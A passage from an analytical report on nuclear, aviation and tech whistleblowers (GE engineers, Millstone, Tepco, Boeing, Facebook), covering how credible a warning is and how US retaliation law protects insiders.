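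The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and GE both answered that the engineers had found nothing new. The NRC told a congressman that a special task group had re-examined each of Pollard's technical points and found that it had already been adequately considered. The agency concluded the same about the GE engineers' concerns. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that reviews reactor licences, had set up five working groups to examine the charges. In March, according to the transcript of the committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a GE manager said that the industry's critics had failed to produce "a single new issue".

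The committee's own answer was more qualified. In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, its chairman, Moeller (1976), told Congress that most of the issues were familiar, but he listed six that the committee had not considered before. NRC staff had looked at four of these, including the need to update training simulators, but had not told the committee because they saw no problem. The other two concerned recent experiments on core spray and whether standard control rooms would reduce human error.

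Core spray is an emergency system that showers water on hot fuel when a reactor loses its coolant. GE measured the spray pattern in air at room temperature. The three engineers cited European tests and said GE's measurements could not show whether the system would work in an accident. In 1974 a Swedish manufacturer had found that a nozzle's cone of spray can narrow in steam, which might leave some of the fuel with less water. GE then tested its own nozzles in steam and found that the spray narrowed significantly from some but hardly changed from others.

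GE argued that steam's effect on the sprays did not matter much. The sprays from many nozzles overlap, each reactor typically has two full spray systems, and in all but the earliest models water rising from below would cool the fuel even if the sprays removed no heat. NRC staff also saw no significant danger, although GE continued to study the very early reactors. The engineers were right about the effect of steam, but their warning that it could lead to a meltdown was much less well supported. The episode still exposed a gap in oversight, because the advisory committee had never received the minutes of a September 1974 meeting at which GE and NRC staff discussed the matter.

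Moeller also corrected Pollard, who had quoted a document that described committee members as "appalled" in 1970 by the electrical layout at Indian Point 2. The committee's minutes did not contain that word, but they did show that members were dissatisfied, and the company later made changes.

Much of the dispute concerned the burden of proof. Pollard thought regulators should let a plant run only if they had sound technical evidence that it was safe, rather than wait for the public to prove it unsafe. GE replied that designers build in wide safety margins, so a plant could keep running while engineers studied a new problem and made easy temporary changes.

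The advisory committee sided with GE, within limits. It would tolerate many minor unsolved problems at once, but only a few that could lead to a serious accident. As an interim target, it suggested keeping the chance of an accident with serious public consequences below one in a million per reactor per year. But it admitted that nobody had a well-defined way to allow for uncertainty about such rare events, so engineers had to judge how many open problems were too many.

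### Proposition 15

The GE engineers left to campaign for Proposition 15, an initiative already on California's June ballot. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) describes its terms. Unless the $560 million federal limit on total liability for a nuclear accident was removed within a year, California's reactors would have to cut their output to 60% of capacity. The state legislature would also have to find, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Without those findings, the state would allow no new plants after June 1979 and would phase out the existing ones by 1987.

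On 8 June voters rejected the initiative by two to one. Utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to spend against it, while its supporters had $1 million. Money was probably not the only reason for the defeat. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that stood to lose from the measure, concluded that voters had found it too drastic.

The legislature had also given voters a milder alternative six days before the vote by passing three laws that applied only to new reactors. Two barred new plants until the legislature had reviewed findings that the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing used fuel and a demonstrated way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The Environmental Law Reporter said these laws might have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was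 premature.

The condition on waste disposal was still in force in 2025, according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which credits the campaign that the engineers joined. The timing suggests that the threat of the initiative prompted the legislature to act. The engineers' influence is much harder to establish, because activists had put the measure on the ballot before the engineers resigned. The lasting restriction also concerned waste, whereas most of the engineers' technical evidence was about how reactors behave in an accident.

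### From the Mark I to Fukushima

Mark I owners soon began to keep the dry well at a higher pressure than the wet well, which reduced the force on the pool. By May 1976 the Northern States Power Company had finished modifications that more than doubled one of the safety margins at its Monticello reactor in Minnesota, according to its *Letter Dated May 10, 1976* (1976). The company had set out the plan in a letter of 6 February, only four days after the GE resignations, so the resignations are unlikely to have caused it.

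The full reassessment took years. The NRC published its evaluation of the Mark I programme in July 1980, and work on the similar Mark II was still unfinished in May 1982, when Bridenbaugh testified against a licence for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Unlike Lochridge, who had lost touch with Titan's technology, Bridenbaugh had kept up with the research as a consultant. He could point to possible damage to valves between the two chambers, a problem the NRC had raised that same month. He also recalled early meetings at which the industry's representatives could not tell the NRC which country some test data came from. The data were German, and their owners considered them proprietary.

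Hanauer's internal memo eventually became public too. In 1978, after members of Congress had taken it up, the NRC answered it in *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*. Hanauer had stayed in government, so the memo drew an official response without anyone resigning.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It was not a GE reactor, but the accident produced hydrogen, which can burn or explode. Citing this, NRC staff proposed filling all Mark I and Mark II containments with inert gas to keep hydrogen from igniting. The accident also supported the 1976 complaints about simulators and control rooms, because operators had misread the reactor's condition and cut back its emergency cooling. NRC staff later recommended further improvements to Mark I plants as a group, but found a weaker case for other types of containment.

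In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Fuel melted in three reactors, and their containments failed. The GE engineers had foreseen only part of this disaster, although Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* presented it as the one they had warned about. Bridenbaugh's main technical warning was about the sudden forces when a pipe breaks and steam rushes into the pool. At Fukushima the pumps lost power, and heat and pressure built up over hours and days, which stronger supports for the pool would not have prevented.

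Bridenbaugh was right that GE had overlooked important forces in the Mark I, as the owners' modifications confirm. Fukushima supports Hanauer's general doubt about pressure suppression more than it supports the specific warning of 1976. Bridenbaugh was fairly cautious in 2011, saying that even after the modifications the Mark I was a little more likely than other designs to lose containment in an accident.

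### George Galatis and Millstone

George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the company's Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was exceeding its own safety limits. He still worked for the company at the time.

Every 18 months Millstone 1 shut down so that workers could replace some of its fuel. Used fuel stays hot, so they moved it into a deep pool of water. Normally they were supposed to let the fuel cool for 250 hours and then move only a third of it. Galatis found that they routinely moved all of it, sometimes after only 65 hours. With that much heat in the pool, the water could boil and release radioactive steam. The shortcuts cut about two weeks from each refuelling, and replacement electricity cost $500,000 a day, so they saved the company roughly $7 million each time.

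When Galatis went to the NRC, he learned that officials had known about the practice for years. In August 1995 he and a campaign group, We the People, filed a petition alleging that the agency had knowingly let the plant violate its licence for two decades. He also reported subtle harassment and intimidation. Time put him on its cover on 4 March 1996.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency, largely agreed with Galatis. Millstone 1 had operated outside the conditions it was designed for, and for about ten years operators had run the fuel pool's cooling system in a way that no plant procedure covered. The NRC already knew most of what Galatis told it about the pool, but he had shown the public what the agency was willing to tolerate. Other critics thought the problem went well beyond Millstone. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project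 on Government Oversight, found that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an independent third party to oversee how Millstone handled employees' safety concerns. The NRC thus treated the company's response to its staff as a safety matter separate from the state of the fuel pool. Millstone 1 closed permanently in July 1998.

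In May 1996 the NRC also issued a policy statement saying that it expected every licensee to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise concerns. Managers in such a workplace review concerns promptly, deal with the most serious ones first and tell employees what they have decided. The policy was not binding, although a federal statute separately forbids retaliation against nuclear workers who report hazards.

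The NRC had published a draft of the policy in February 1995, six months before Galatis filed his petition, so the petition could not have prompted it. He may have made the final version, which appeared two months after the Time cover, seem more urgent, but the Millstone order is much more closely connected to his case.

### Kei Sugaoka and Tokyo Electric

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector who had worked for GE at Fukushima Daiichi, reported a suspected cover-up to Japan's nuclear regulator, which had not known about it. He believed that the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), was concealing a cracked steam dryer, according to the New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan’s Nuclear Collusion* (2011). A steam dryer removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He also reported that someone had edited inspection videotapes to hide the repairs,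 according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an account by the antinuclear group behind Nuke Info Tokyo. The sources disagree about whether he still worked for GE when he came forward.

Sugaoka wrote to the authorities on 3 July 2000, giving his real name and address. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), which relied on unnamed sources, describes what followed. The next day officials asked Tepco to check its reports, and within hours the company replied that it could not confirm any problem. Officials inspected the reactor in September and found nothing. In December they sent Tepco documents containing Sugaoka's name and signature, in violation of government policy.

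According to some sources in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, the inspection may have failed because Tepco had already destroyed records and repaired the equipment. In May 2002 Tepco and GE began a joint investigation. On 29 August, more than two years after Sugaoka's letter, the regulator announced that Tepco had falsified inspection records for years. It said it had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure of its power to investigate. The first excuse is hard to accept because the regulator had given Tepco his name. The minister responsible conceded that two years was "too long", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*.

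The regulator examined 29 suspected false reports, and its preliminary findings varied widely:

| Preliminary finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possible failure to meet technical requirements | 6 |
| Neglect or falsification of inspection results | 5 |
| Inappropriate attitude to safety | 4 |
| No problem identified | 14 |

The most serious cases were cracks in the steam dryer and in the core shrouds of five reactors. A core shroud is a steel cylinder around the fuel that directs the flow of cooling water. The regulator maintained that the cracks did not make the reactors unsafe, but Nuke Info Tokyo pointed out that the regulator's assessment relied on Tepco's own calculations.

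Tepco's president resigned, and the company agreed to shut five reactors for inspection, the Christian Science Monitor reported. Investigators then discovered that Tepco had pumped compressed air into a reactor's containment to make it pass a leak test, and the government suspended that reactor for a year. Other utilities had also concealed cracks. So many reactors stopped for re-inspection that Tepco's region came close to a power shortage in the summer of 2003, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*. In 2007 Tepco admitted falsifying data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002, Dawn reported.

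In December 2002, parliament amended the law to make companies' own inspections a legal duty. These inspections had been voluntary, and most of the falsification had occurred in them. The government also introduced a standard for judging whether a reactor could safely run with a known crack. Nuke Info Tokyo criticized the standard as a way to cut maintenance costs and weaken safety. A reasonable argument for it is that the existing standard covered only design and modification, and a company with no lawful way to run a reactor with a harmless crack has a reason to hide the crack.

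A recent case suggests that Japanese regulators have become better at protecting informants. In February 2025 a whistleblower used the reactor law's reporting system to reveal that Chubu Electric had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, a newer agency, normally publishes its dealings with power companies. In this case it withheld them until the company confirmed the misconduct in December, partly to protect the source, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026).

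### Accidents, campaigners and insiders

The 1976 resignations drew attention and investigation, but there is little sign that they led to new rules. In the same month, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff read the Reed Report, GE's critical study of its own reactors, at GE's Washington offices. According to the NRC, they found no new safety concerns in it. The resignations may have prompted that visit, but the only evidence is the timing. A 1981 NRC report, which Bridenbaugh attached to his testimony, traces the requirements for the closely related Mark II to large-scale tests and to letters the agency sent in April 1975. The engineers probably made it harder for the NRC to let the work lapse, though nobody can show that it would have lapsed without them.

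The Browns Ferry fire could explain the later attention to fires and cables, but it also helped cause the engineers' warnings. It convinced Minor that some safety systems were inadequate, and it happened ten months before Pollard objected to the cables at Indian Point. Officials had studied the fire themselves, so anyone who credits the engineers with that later attention would have to separate their influence from the fire's.

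The accident at Three Mile Island is the best-supported cause of change in American reactor regulation. *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in the field's first fifty years. NRC staff cited the accident when they proposed inert gas for the Mark I, which is stronger evidence of causation than any linking the engineers' resignations to a rule. Similarly, the antinuclear movement is the best-supported cause of California's restriction on new plants. The engineers gave that campaign technical credibility, but it already had an organisation and a place on the ballot.

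Of these insiders, Sugaoka has the best claim to have caused a change in the law. Japan's last major nuclear accident had been in 1999, at a fuel plant in Tokai, and an ordinary inspection had found nothing even after he told officials where to look. Without his letter, the falsified records would probably have stayed hidden for much longer. But the regulator had its own reasons to want a more lenient standard for cracks, since it hoped to keep reactors running for more of the year. He therefore deserves more credit for the legal duty to inspect than for the rest of the reform.

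## Why were some warnings believed and acted on while others were not?

Officials who receive a warning seldom know at first whether it is true. Kei Sugaoka's report about Tokyo Electric was accurate, yet inspectors found nothing. Officials in that position have to judge how likely someone would be to send such a letter if nothing were wrong.

### What a warning is worth as evidence

Economists use the term costly signalling for behaviour that reveals something about people because it would be too hard to fake. Michael Spence used education as his example in the 1970s. An employer can infer from a difficult degree that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students would have found it much harder to finish. Similarly, a warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people would give it if the danger were real but not otherwise.

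Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 plants and believes that 10% of them, or 100, are dangerous. Insiders send a warning from half of the dangerous plants and from 5% of the safe ones, so a warning is ten times likelier where the danger is real. The agency receives 50 true warnings and 45 false ones, and the chance that any one of them is true is 50 ÷ 95, or about 53%. The general rule is

odds after the warning = odds before × how many times likelier a warning is if the danger is real.

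In this example, a warning raises the odds that a plant is dangerous from 1:9 to 10:9. Now suppose that the hope of fame or a reward leads insiders at 25% of the safe plants to give false warnings. A warning is then only twice as likely to come from a dangerous plant as from a safe one. The agency receives 225 false warnings and 50 true ones, so the chance that any one is true falls to about 18%. That might still justify an inspection if an accident could kill hundreds of people, but it would hardly justify an order to close the plant.

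The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the ratio, and an agency can adjust it for each company. In at least 67% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, someone had already blown the whistle on the same organisation. But most of these organisations were very large, so the earlier and later reports may have been unrelated.

Retaliation doesn't make warnings more credible if it deters honest and dishonest people equally. If it silences nine in ten of both, the agency gets 5 true warnings and 4.5 false ones on average, and each is still about 53% likely to be true. But the agency can now infer almost nothing about a plant's safety from the lack of a warning. Before the retaliation, a plant with no warning had a 5.5% chance of being dangerous. Afterwards the chance is 9.6%, just below the agency's initial estimate of 10%.

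Personal sacrifice or risk makes a warning more credible only if it is greater for people whose warnings are false. Checkable details create a greater risk for such people. Jeffrey Wigand told the FDA to look for patents on high-nicotine tobacco, and a search would have exposed him if he had invented the story. Testifying under oath also adds risk, mainly for liars, because they can be prosecuted.

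Rewards do not necessarily lead to many false reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies and found that financial rewards, which are available when the government is the victim, affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. People who bring qui tam suits have to pay for years of litigation without knowing whether they will win, which probably discourages those with weak evidence. Rewarding people merely for attracting attention would not discourage weak claims in this way.

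A second warning that is independent of the first and just as informative would raise the odds in the example from 10:9 to 100:9, or about 92%. But warnings from colleagues who have read the same memo or discussed their fears with each other are not independent. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) describes a worse problem. In its model, a person in power may abuse several victims, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is very large, each victim's decision depends heavily on whether they expect the others to report, and the reports can carry almost no information about what happened. One remedy the paper proposes is to reduce the punishment. The model fits a manager who harasses individuals better than it fits a faulty reactor, which endangers everyone at once and which several engineers can examine.

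### Why agencies should sometimes act on weak reports

An agency that acts on a warning may reveal who sent it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), model this as a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and an insider who can report. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the insider if the authority intervenes. If the authority responds too readily to reports, the wrongdoer can treat every intervention as proof that the insider talked, and insiders stop reporting.

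Suppose only one engineer knows about a fault, and her manager threatens to punish her if inspectors ever arrive. If the agency inspects after every report and at no other time, reporting raises her chance of punishment from zero to 100%. The manager also loses nothing by making the threat, because it keeps her quiet and he never has to carry it out.

Now suppose the agency inspects 80% of the plants it receives reports about and 30% of the others, perhaps because of an odd figure in a filing or a vague anonymous call. Reporting then raises her chance of punishment from 30% to 80%, half the previous increase. The manager must also either punish loyal engineers who said nothing or reveal that he was bluffing. Following up weak leads therefore helps protect people who send strong reports.

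This protection takes up inspectors' time at plants where nothing is wrong. It also suits fraud better than physical danger. An agency can wait a year to act on a credible report of false accounting, but it would be reckless to ignore one in five credible reports about a reactor. For lethal hazards, most of the protection therefore has to come from additional inspections. Japanese officials gave Sugaoka almost no protection. They questioned Tokyo Electric the day after he wrote, so the company could infer that someone had probably talked, and months later they sent it his name.

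### Ed Pierson and Boeing

Lists of famous whistleblowers consist mostly of people whose warnings were acted on, so it helps to examine one that was not. Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX airliner. In early 2018, late parts deliveries disrupted the work. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told Congress that the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level, planned overtime more than doubled and quality problems increased by over 30%. Boeing was nevertheless raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

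On 9 June Pierson bypassed several layers of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and asked Campbell to stop the production line until workers had safely finished the waiting aircraft. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before the schedule, but he did not stop the line. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said he had seen military units shut down over less serious problems. According to Pierson, Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson took early retirement on 1 August.

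Stopping the production line would have been costly for Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an estimate that Boeing made $12–15 million on each aircraft, or $624–780 million a month at full production. That summer, Pierson warned only Boeing, which had the most to lose by believing him, and not the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. The FAA also delegated some of its checks to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

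On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and spoke to its lawyers in January. In February one of the lawyers replied that the company's data showed no sign of hidden quality or safety problems. Pierson then wrote to the board. Less than three weeks later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

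He turned to the authorities only after that. The National Transportation Safety Board interviewed him in June and told him in August that his concerns were outside its role in the crash investigations. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress pressed it at a public hearing.

Pierson's warning did not predict the cause of the crashes. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and he had known nothing about its design. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash. That finding is more persuasive because the committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were harshly critical of Boeing. Boeing called the suggested link "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*.

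Pierson objected that nobody had explained why the sensors on two nearly new aircraft had failed. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker for Lion Air because, by his own testimony, mechanics had removed that aircraft's faulty sensor before the fatal flight. His warning still deserved a proper investigation in June 2018, because exhausted workers and rising defects are dangerous in an aircraft factory whether or not they caused the two crashes.

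Congress passed a reform act in December 2020. According to *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, the Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to set up confidential reporting systems for employees. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of critical systems. Pierson had made seven recommendations, including limits on factory workers' hours and a requirement for FAA approval before Boeing increased production, but the summary mentions neither of these.

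National Law Review's *How Many Whistleblowers Does It Take to Make Flying Safe* credits the Act to industry engineers who approached a Senate committee. The engineers may well be the reason the Act includes the parts about employees' reports, but they came forward after the crashes, and the 346 deaths would have put great pressure on Congress even without them. The Act changed what the FAA demanded, and the new requirements greatly prolonged the approval of the smallest MAX, which the agency certified only in August 2026, as Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reported. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production in January 2024, but only after a panel had blown out of one of the aircraft in flight.

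### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, an important objection because it changed what the figure meant. The company also said that Haugen had not worked on the subject, but that mattered much less because the research was its own.

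Within about five weeks in October and November 2021, she testified to the US Senate, a committee of the British Parliament and the European Parliament. The same witness thus presented much the same documents to three legislatures, and the results differed:

- **United States.** Senators from both parties praised her, but a bill on children's online safety did not pass the Senate until July 2024, and the House of Representatives let it lapse without a vote. Dozens of states sued the company in 2023 under existing laws.
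- **Britain.** The government had published a draft online safety law in May 2021, five months before she testified. Parliament passed the final version in September 2023.
- **European Union.** The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020. Legislators agreed on the text in April 2022. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, submit to audits and give approved researchers access to data.

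Britain and the European Union had already drafted their laws when Haugen came forward, so she could not have prompted the proposals. She could give legislators evidence for strict terms and make it harder for the company to argue that the risks were speculative. The United States had no bill at a similar stage with a government majority behind it. It also has stronger constitutional protection for speech and more points at which opponents can block a bill, so the lack of such a bill only partly explains the different outcome.

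### Comparing the cases

The table compares these two cases with the earlier ones. "Records" means documents the insider supplied or told investigators where to find, and "victims" means people who had visibly suffered harm by the time the insider first gave the warning.

| Insider | Records | Corroboration | Expertise | Broken law | Victims | Willing receiver with legal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
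| Lochridge (Titan) | Some | Too late | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No action before five deaths |
| DeNoble and Wigand (tobacco) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | FDA rule, lost in court |
| Williams (tobacco) | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Same rule |
| Franklin (Neurontin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Guilty plea, $430 million |
| Thakur (Ranbaxy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but slow | Import ban, $500 million |
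| Eckard (GSK) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Guilty plea, $750 million |
| Graham (Vioxx) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Congress, not his managers | Some influence on the 2007 Act |
| Pollard and the GE engineers | Some | Partial | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Hearings, no clear new rule |
| Galatis (Millstone) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After publicity | Order on employees' concerns |
| Sugaoka (Tokyo Electric) | Some | After two years | Yes | Partly | No | Reluctant | Inspections became a legal duty |
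| Pierson (Boeing) | Yes | Partial | Yes | Not shown | No | No | No action before 346 deaths |
| Haugen (Facebook) | Yes | Yes | Partial | Disputed | Yes | Britain and the EU | Support for laws already drafted |

Expertise does not explain which warnings succeeded, because nearly everyone in the table had it. The clearest exception is Merrell Williams, a paralegal whose copied documents helped the FDA more than most scientists' testimony could have. Personal sacrifice doesn't explain it either. Lochridge lost his job and faced a lawsuit without persuading anyone to stop Titan, while Graham kept his post and influenced a statute.

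Visible victims seem to matter for new laws but not for enforcement. Warnings from Franklin, Thakur and Eckard all led to enforcement without pointing to an identified patient who was harmed. Congress acted on aircraft design after two crashes and on drug safety after Vioxx harmed patients. Visible victims are not enough on their own, however, since smokers had been dying for decades before the FDA acted.

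Whether a warning described a broken law is a better guide to whether officials acted on it. In the three cases that ended in guilty pleas, prosecutors could apply existing rules. Lochridge and the GE engineers described dangers that were not clearly illegal, so officials could disagree about whether they needed to act. Records helped in most of the successful cases, but Pierson also had plenty of them and did not succeed.

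Whether the recipient had legal power and wanted to use it best separates the cases. This explanation is partly circular, because it is easy to call a recipient willing once it has acted, so a fairer test is what it had done before the warning. The FDA was already investigating cigarettes when it contacted DeNoble, and Britain and the European Union were already drafting laws when Haugen arrived. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the reactors that Pollard and Galatis criticised, and FDA managers had approved Vioxx, so both would have had to admit a mistake. Thakur's case also fits, since the FDA acted most slowly on Ranbaxy drugs that it had already approved.

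The table's twelve cases, most of them well known, can suggest such a pattern but not establish it. Some of the entries, especially those on corroboration, also depend on judgement.

### Measured effects in fraud cases

Research on corporate fraud offers much larger samples. Dyck and colleagues asked who had brought each fraud to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Their 2007 draft gives these shares:

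| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Employees revealed about three times as many frauds as the SEC, which had the legal duty to police the market, but they still revealed fewer than one in five. The sample contains only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows whether employees knew about the others. In the 2010 version, Dyck and colleagues concluded that the wish for a good reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists.

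A warning can also strengthen a case the authorities would have brought anyway. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, examined 1,133 actions by the SEC and the Department of Justice between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. They adjusted for the size of the company, the length and seriousness of the violation, and whether the company cooperated. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were on average about $77 million higher for companies and $39 million higher for their employees, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer.

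Across the 145 actions, the difference comes to $16.9 billion, or 21% of all penalties in the sample. The researchers attribute it to the information whistleblowers provide, but it could also arise because people are more willing to report the worst frauds, or the ones with the best evidence. A second method, designed to reduce this problem, gave a larger share of 27.5%, but no statistical adjustment can account for evidence that only the investigators saw. The study also counted complaints made at any time before the proceedings ended, so some whistleblowers may have joined cases that were already strong.

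Whistleblowers have a mixed effect on the speed of enforcement. Enforcement lasted about ten months longer in total when one was involved, according to the 2015 summary, but the published article, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, reports that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both can be true, since a tip may start a case early and then give investigators more to examine.

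### Why forecasts of danger are harder to judge

A warning about fraud concerns something that has already happened. The law defines the offence, and a court can eventually decide whether the accounts were false. An engineer who warns that a reactor might fail is making a claim about the future. The reactor may run safely for thirty years even if the engineer is right that the risk is too high, and one accident doesn't prove that a forecast was sound, as Pierson's case shows.

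This makes it hard for an agency to learn how much to trust such warnings. The SEC can count how many tips led to a proven fraud and estimate the ratio used in the example above, but a safety regulator that orders a repair may never find out whether it prevented a disaster or wasted money. When no accident happens, the company can say the warning was a false alarm, while the insider can say the company was lucky.

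The incentives to act on fraud reports and safety warnings also differ. A successful fraud case recovers money, which can pay for the investigation and the insider's reward. Acting on a forecast of harm usually costs money at once, and the people it saves will never know they were saved. Higher penalties are also a poor measure of a safety warning's success, because the aim is to prevent harm and a fine after a crash comes too late to do that.

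Insiders can make their forecasts easier to check by tying them to facts about the present. People could argue for years about the GE engineers' claim that core spray might fail in an accident, but GE could test their claim that steam changes the spray pattern. Pierson could not have shown in June 2018 that a 737 MAX would crash, but he had figures on overtime, defects and late work that an FAA inspector with access to Boeing's database could have checked that month.

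## Which legal protections exist for insiders, and do they work?

An insider who hands over good evidence can still lose a job or face a lawsuit for it. The four main legal protections are bans on retaliation, limits on contracts that keep people silent, payments to informants, and secrecy about an informant's identity. Bans on retaliation mostly help after an employer has already punished someone, and secrecy protects informants only until the employer identifies them.

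The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for different industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and the Labor Department handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty of them. The law for nuclear workers is among the stronger ones.

### One engineer's claim under section 211

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for reporting violations of nuclear safety law. Suppose Anna, an engineer at a power station, finds that a backup pump failed a test that the log records as a pass. On 1 March she tells her manager that the false entry breaks the rules. On 15 April the company dismisses her for "poor teamwork".

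The Labor Department's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions*, give Anna 180 days from the day she learned of the decision, so she has until 12 October. She can complain to any OSHA office in any language, including by telephone. Employers must display a notice explaining the law. If Anna's company never did, the 180 days normally don't start until she learns of her rights.

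OSHA will investigate only if Anna can point to evidence of four things: she did something the law protects, the company knew or suspected it, the company punished her, and her report was a contributing factor. A contributing factor need only have played some part in the dismissal. The company fired her six weeks after she spoke up, and that timing may be enough evidence of a link at this stage.

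The company has 20 days to respond. Its main defence is that it would have dismissed Anna anyway, and it must prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". Suppose the report played some part in her dismissal, but a judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired her over her teamwork anyway. The company would lose under section 211, because 60% is not clear and convincing, but it would win under the clean air and drinking water laws, which the same regulations cover and where "more likely than not" is enough.

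OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 30 days of the complaint. If it sides with Anna, it can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, compensate her for other harm and cover her legal costs. But either side can object within 30 days, which suspends the order. A Labor Department administrative law judge then hears the case afresh. If Anna wins again, the company must take her back and pay her lost wages immediately, even if it appeals to the department's review board, and only the compensation for other harm has to wait for the appeal.

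The side that loses before the board can take the case to a federal appeals court. If the department hasn't issued a final order after a year, and Anna hasn't caused the delay through bad faith, she can start again in a federal district court.

In these steps, the Labor Department decides only whether the company punished Anna for her report. It doesn't test the pump, so she could win her case while the pump stays broken. OSHA sends her complaint to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can inspect the plant.

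### How Congress strengthened the nuclear law

Congress passed the original version, then called section 210, in November 1978, less than three years after the General Electric engineers resigned. It would have helped them little even if it had existed in 1976, because they left voluntarily rather than being dismissed for speaking.

The first version of the law gave workers only 30 days to complain and did not mention reports made inside the company. Most courts protected internal reports anyway, but in 1984 the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi refused to protect them. An engineer in those states who reported a problem to her manager first, as most whistleblowers in the drug industry did, could lose her job and have no legal remedy.

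Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1992. According to the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), the amendments protected internal reports and refusals to break the law, extended the deadline for filing complaints to 180 days and introduced the contributing-factor test. They also covered contractors at the government's nuclear weapons plants. A judge had recently dismissed the case of a worker at the Hanford site in Washington state because the law did not cover his employer.

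One congressman used the case of his constituent Carolyn Larry to explain the rule on immediate reinstatement. An administrative law judge decided her claim against Detroit Edison in October 1986, but the Secretary of Labor did not order relief until June 1991. The amendments also benefited employers by requiring a worker to show some evidence before an investigation starts, a rule meant to screen out frivolous complaints.

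The last amendments to section 211, in 2005, extended it to the NRC and the Energy Department as employers and gave employees the right to go to court after a year (Counsel Stack, *Employee protection*). An NRC engineer in Robert Pollard's position could therefore use the section today if the agency punished him for reporting a violation.

### Bans on retaliation in other industries

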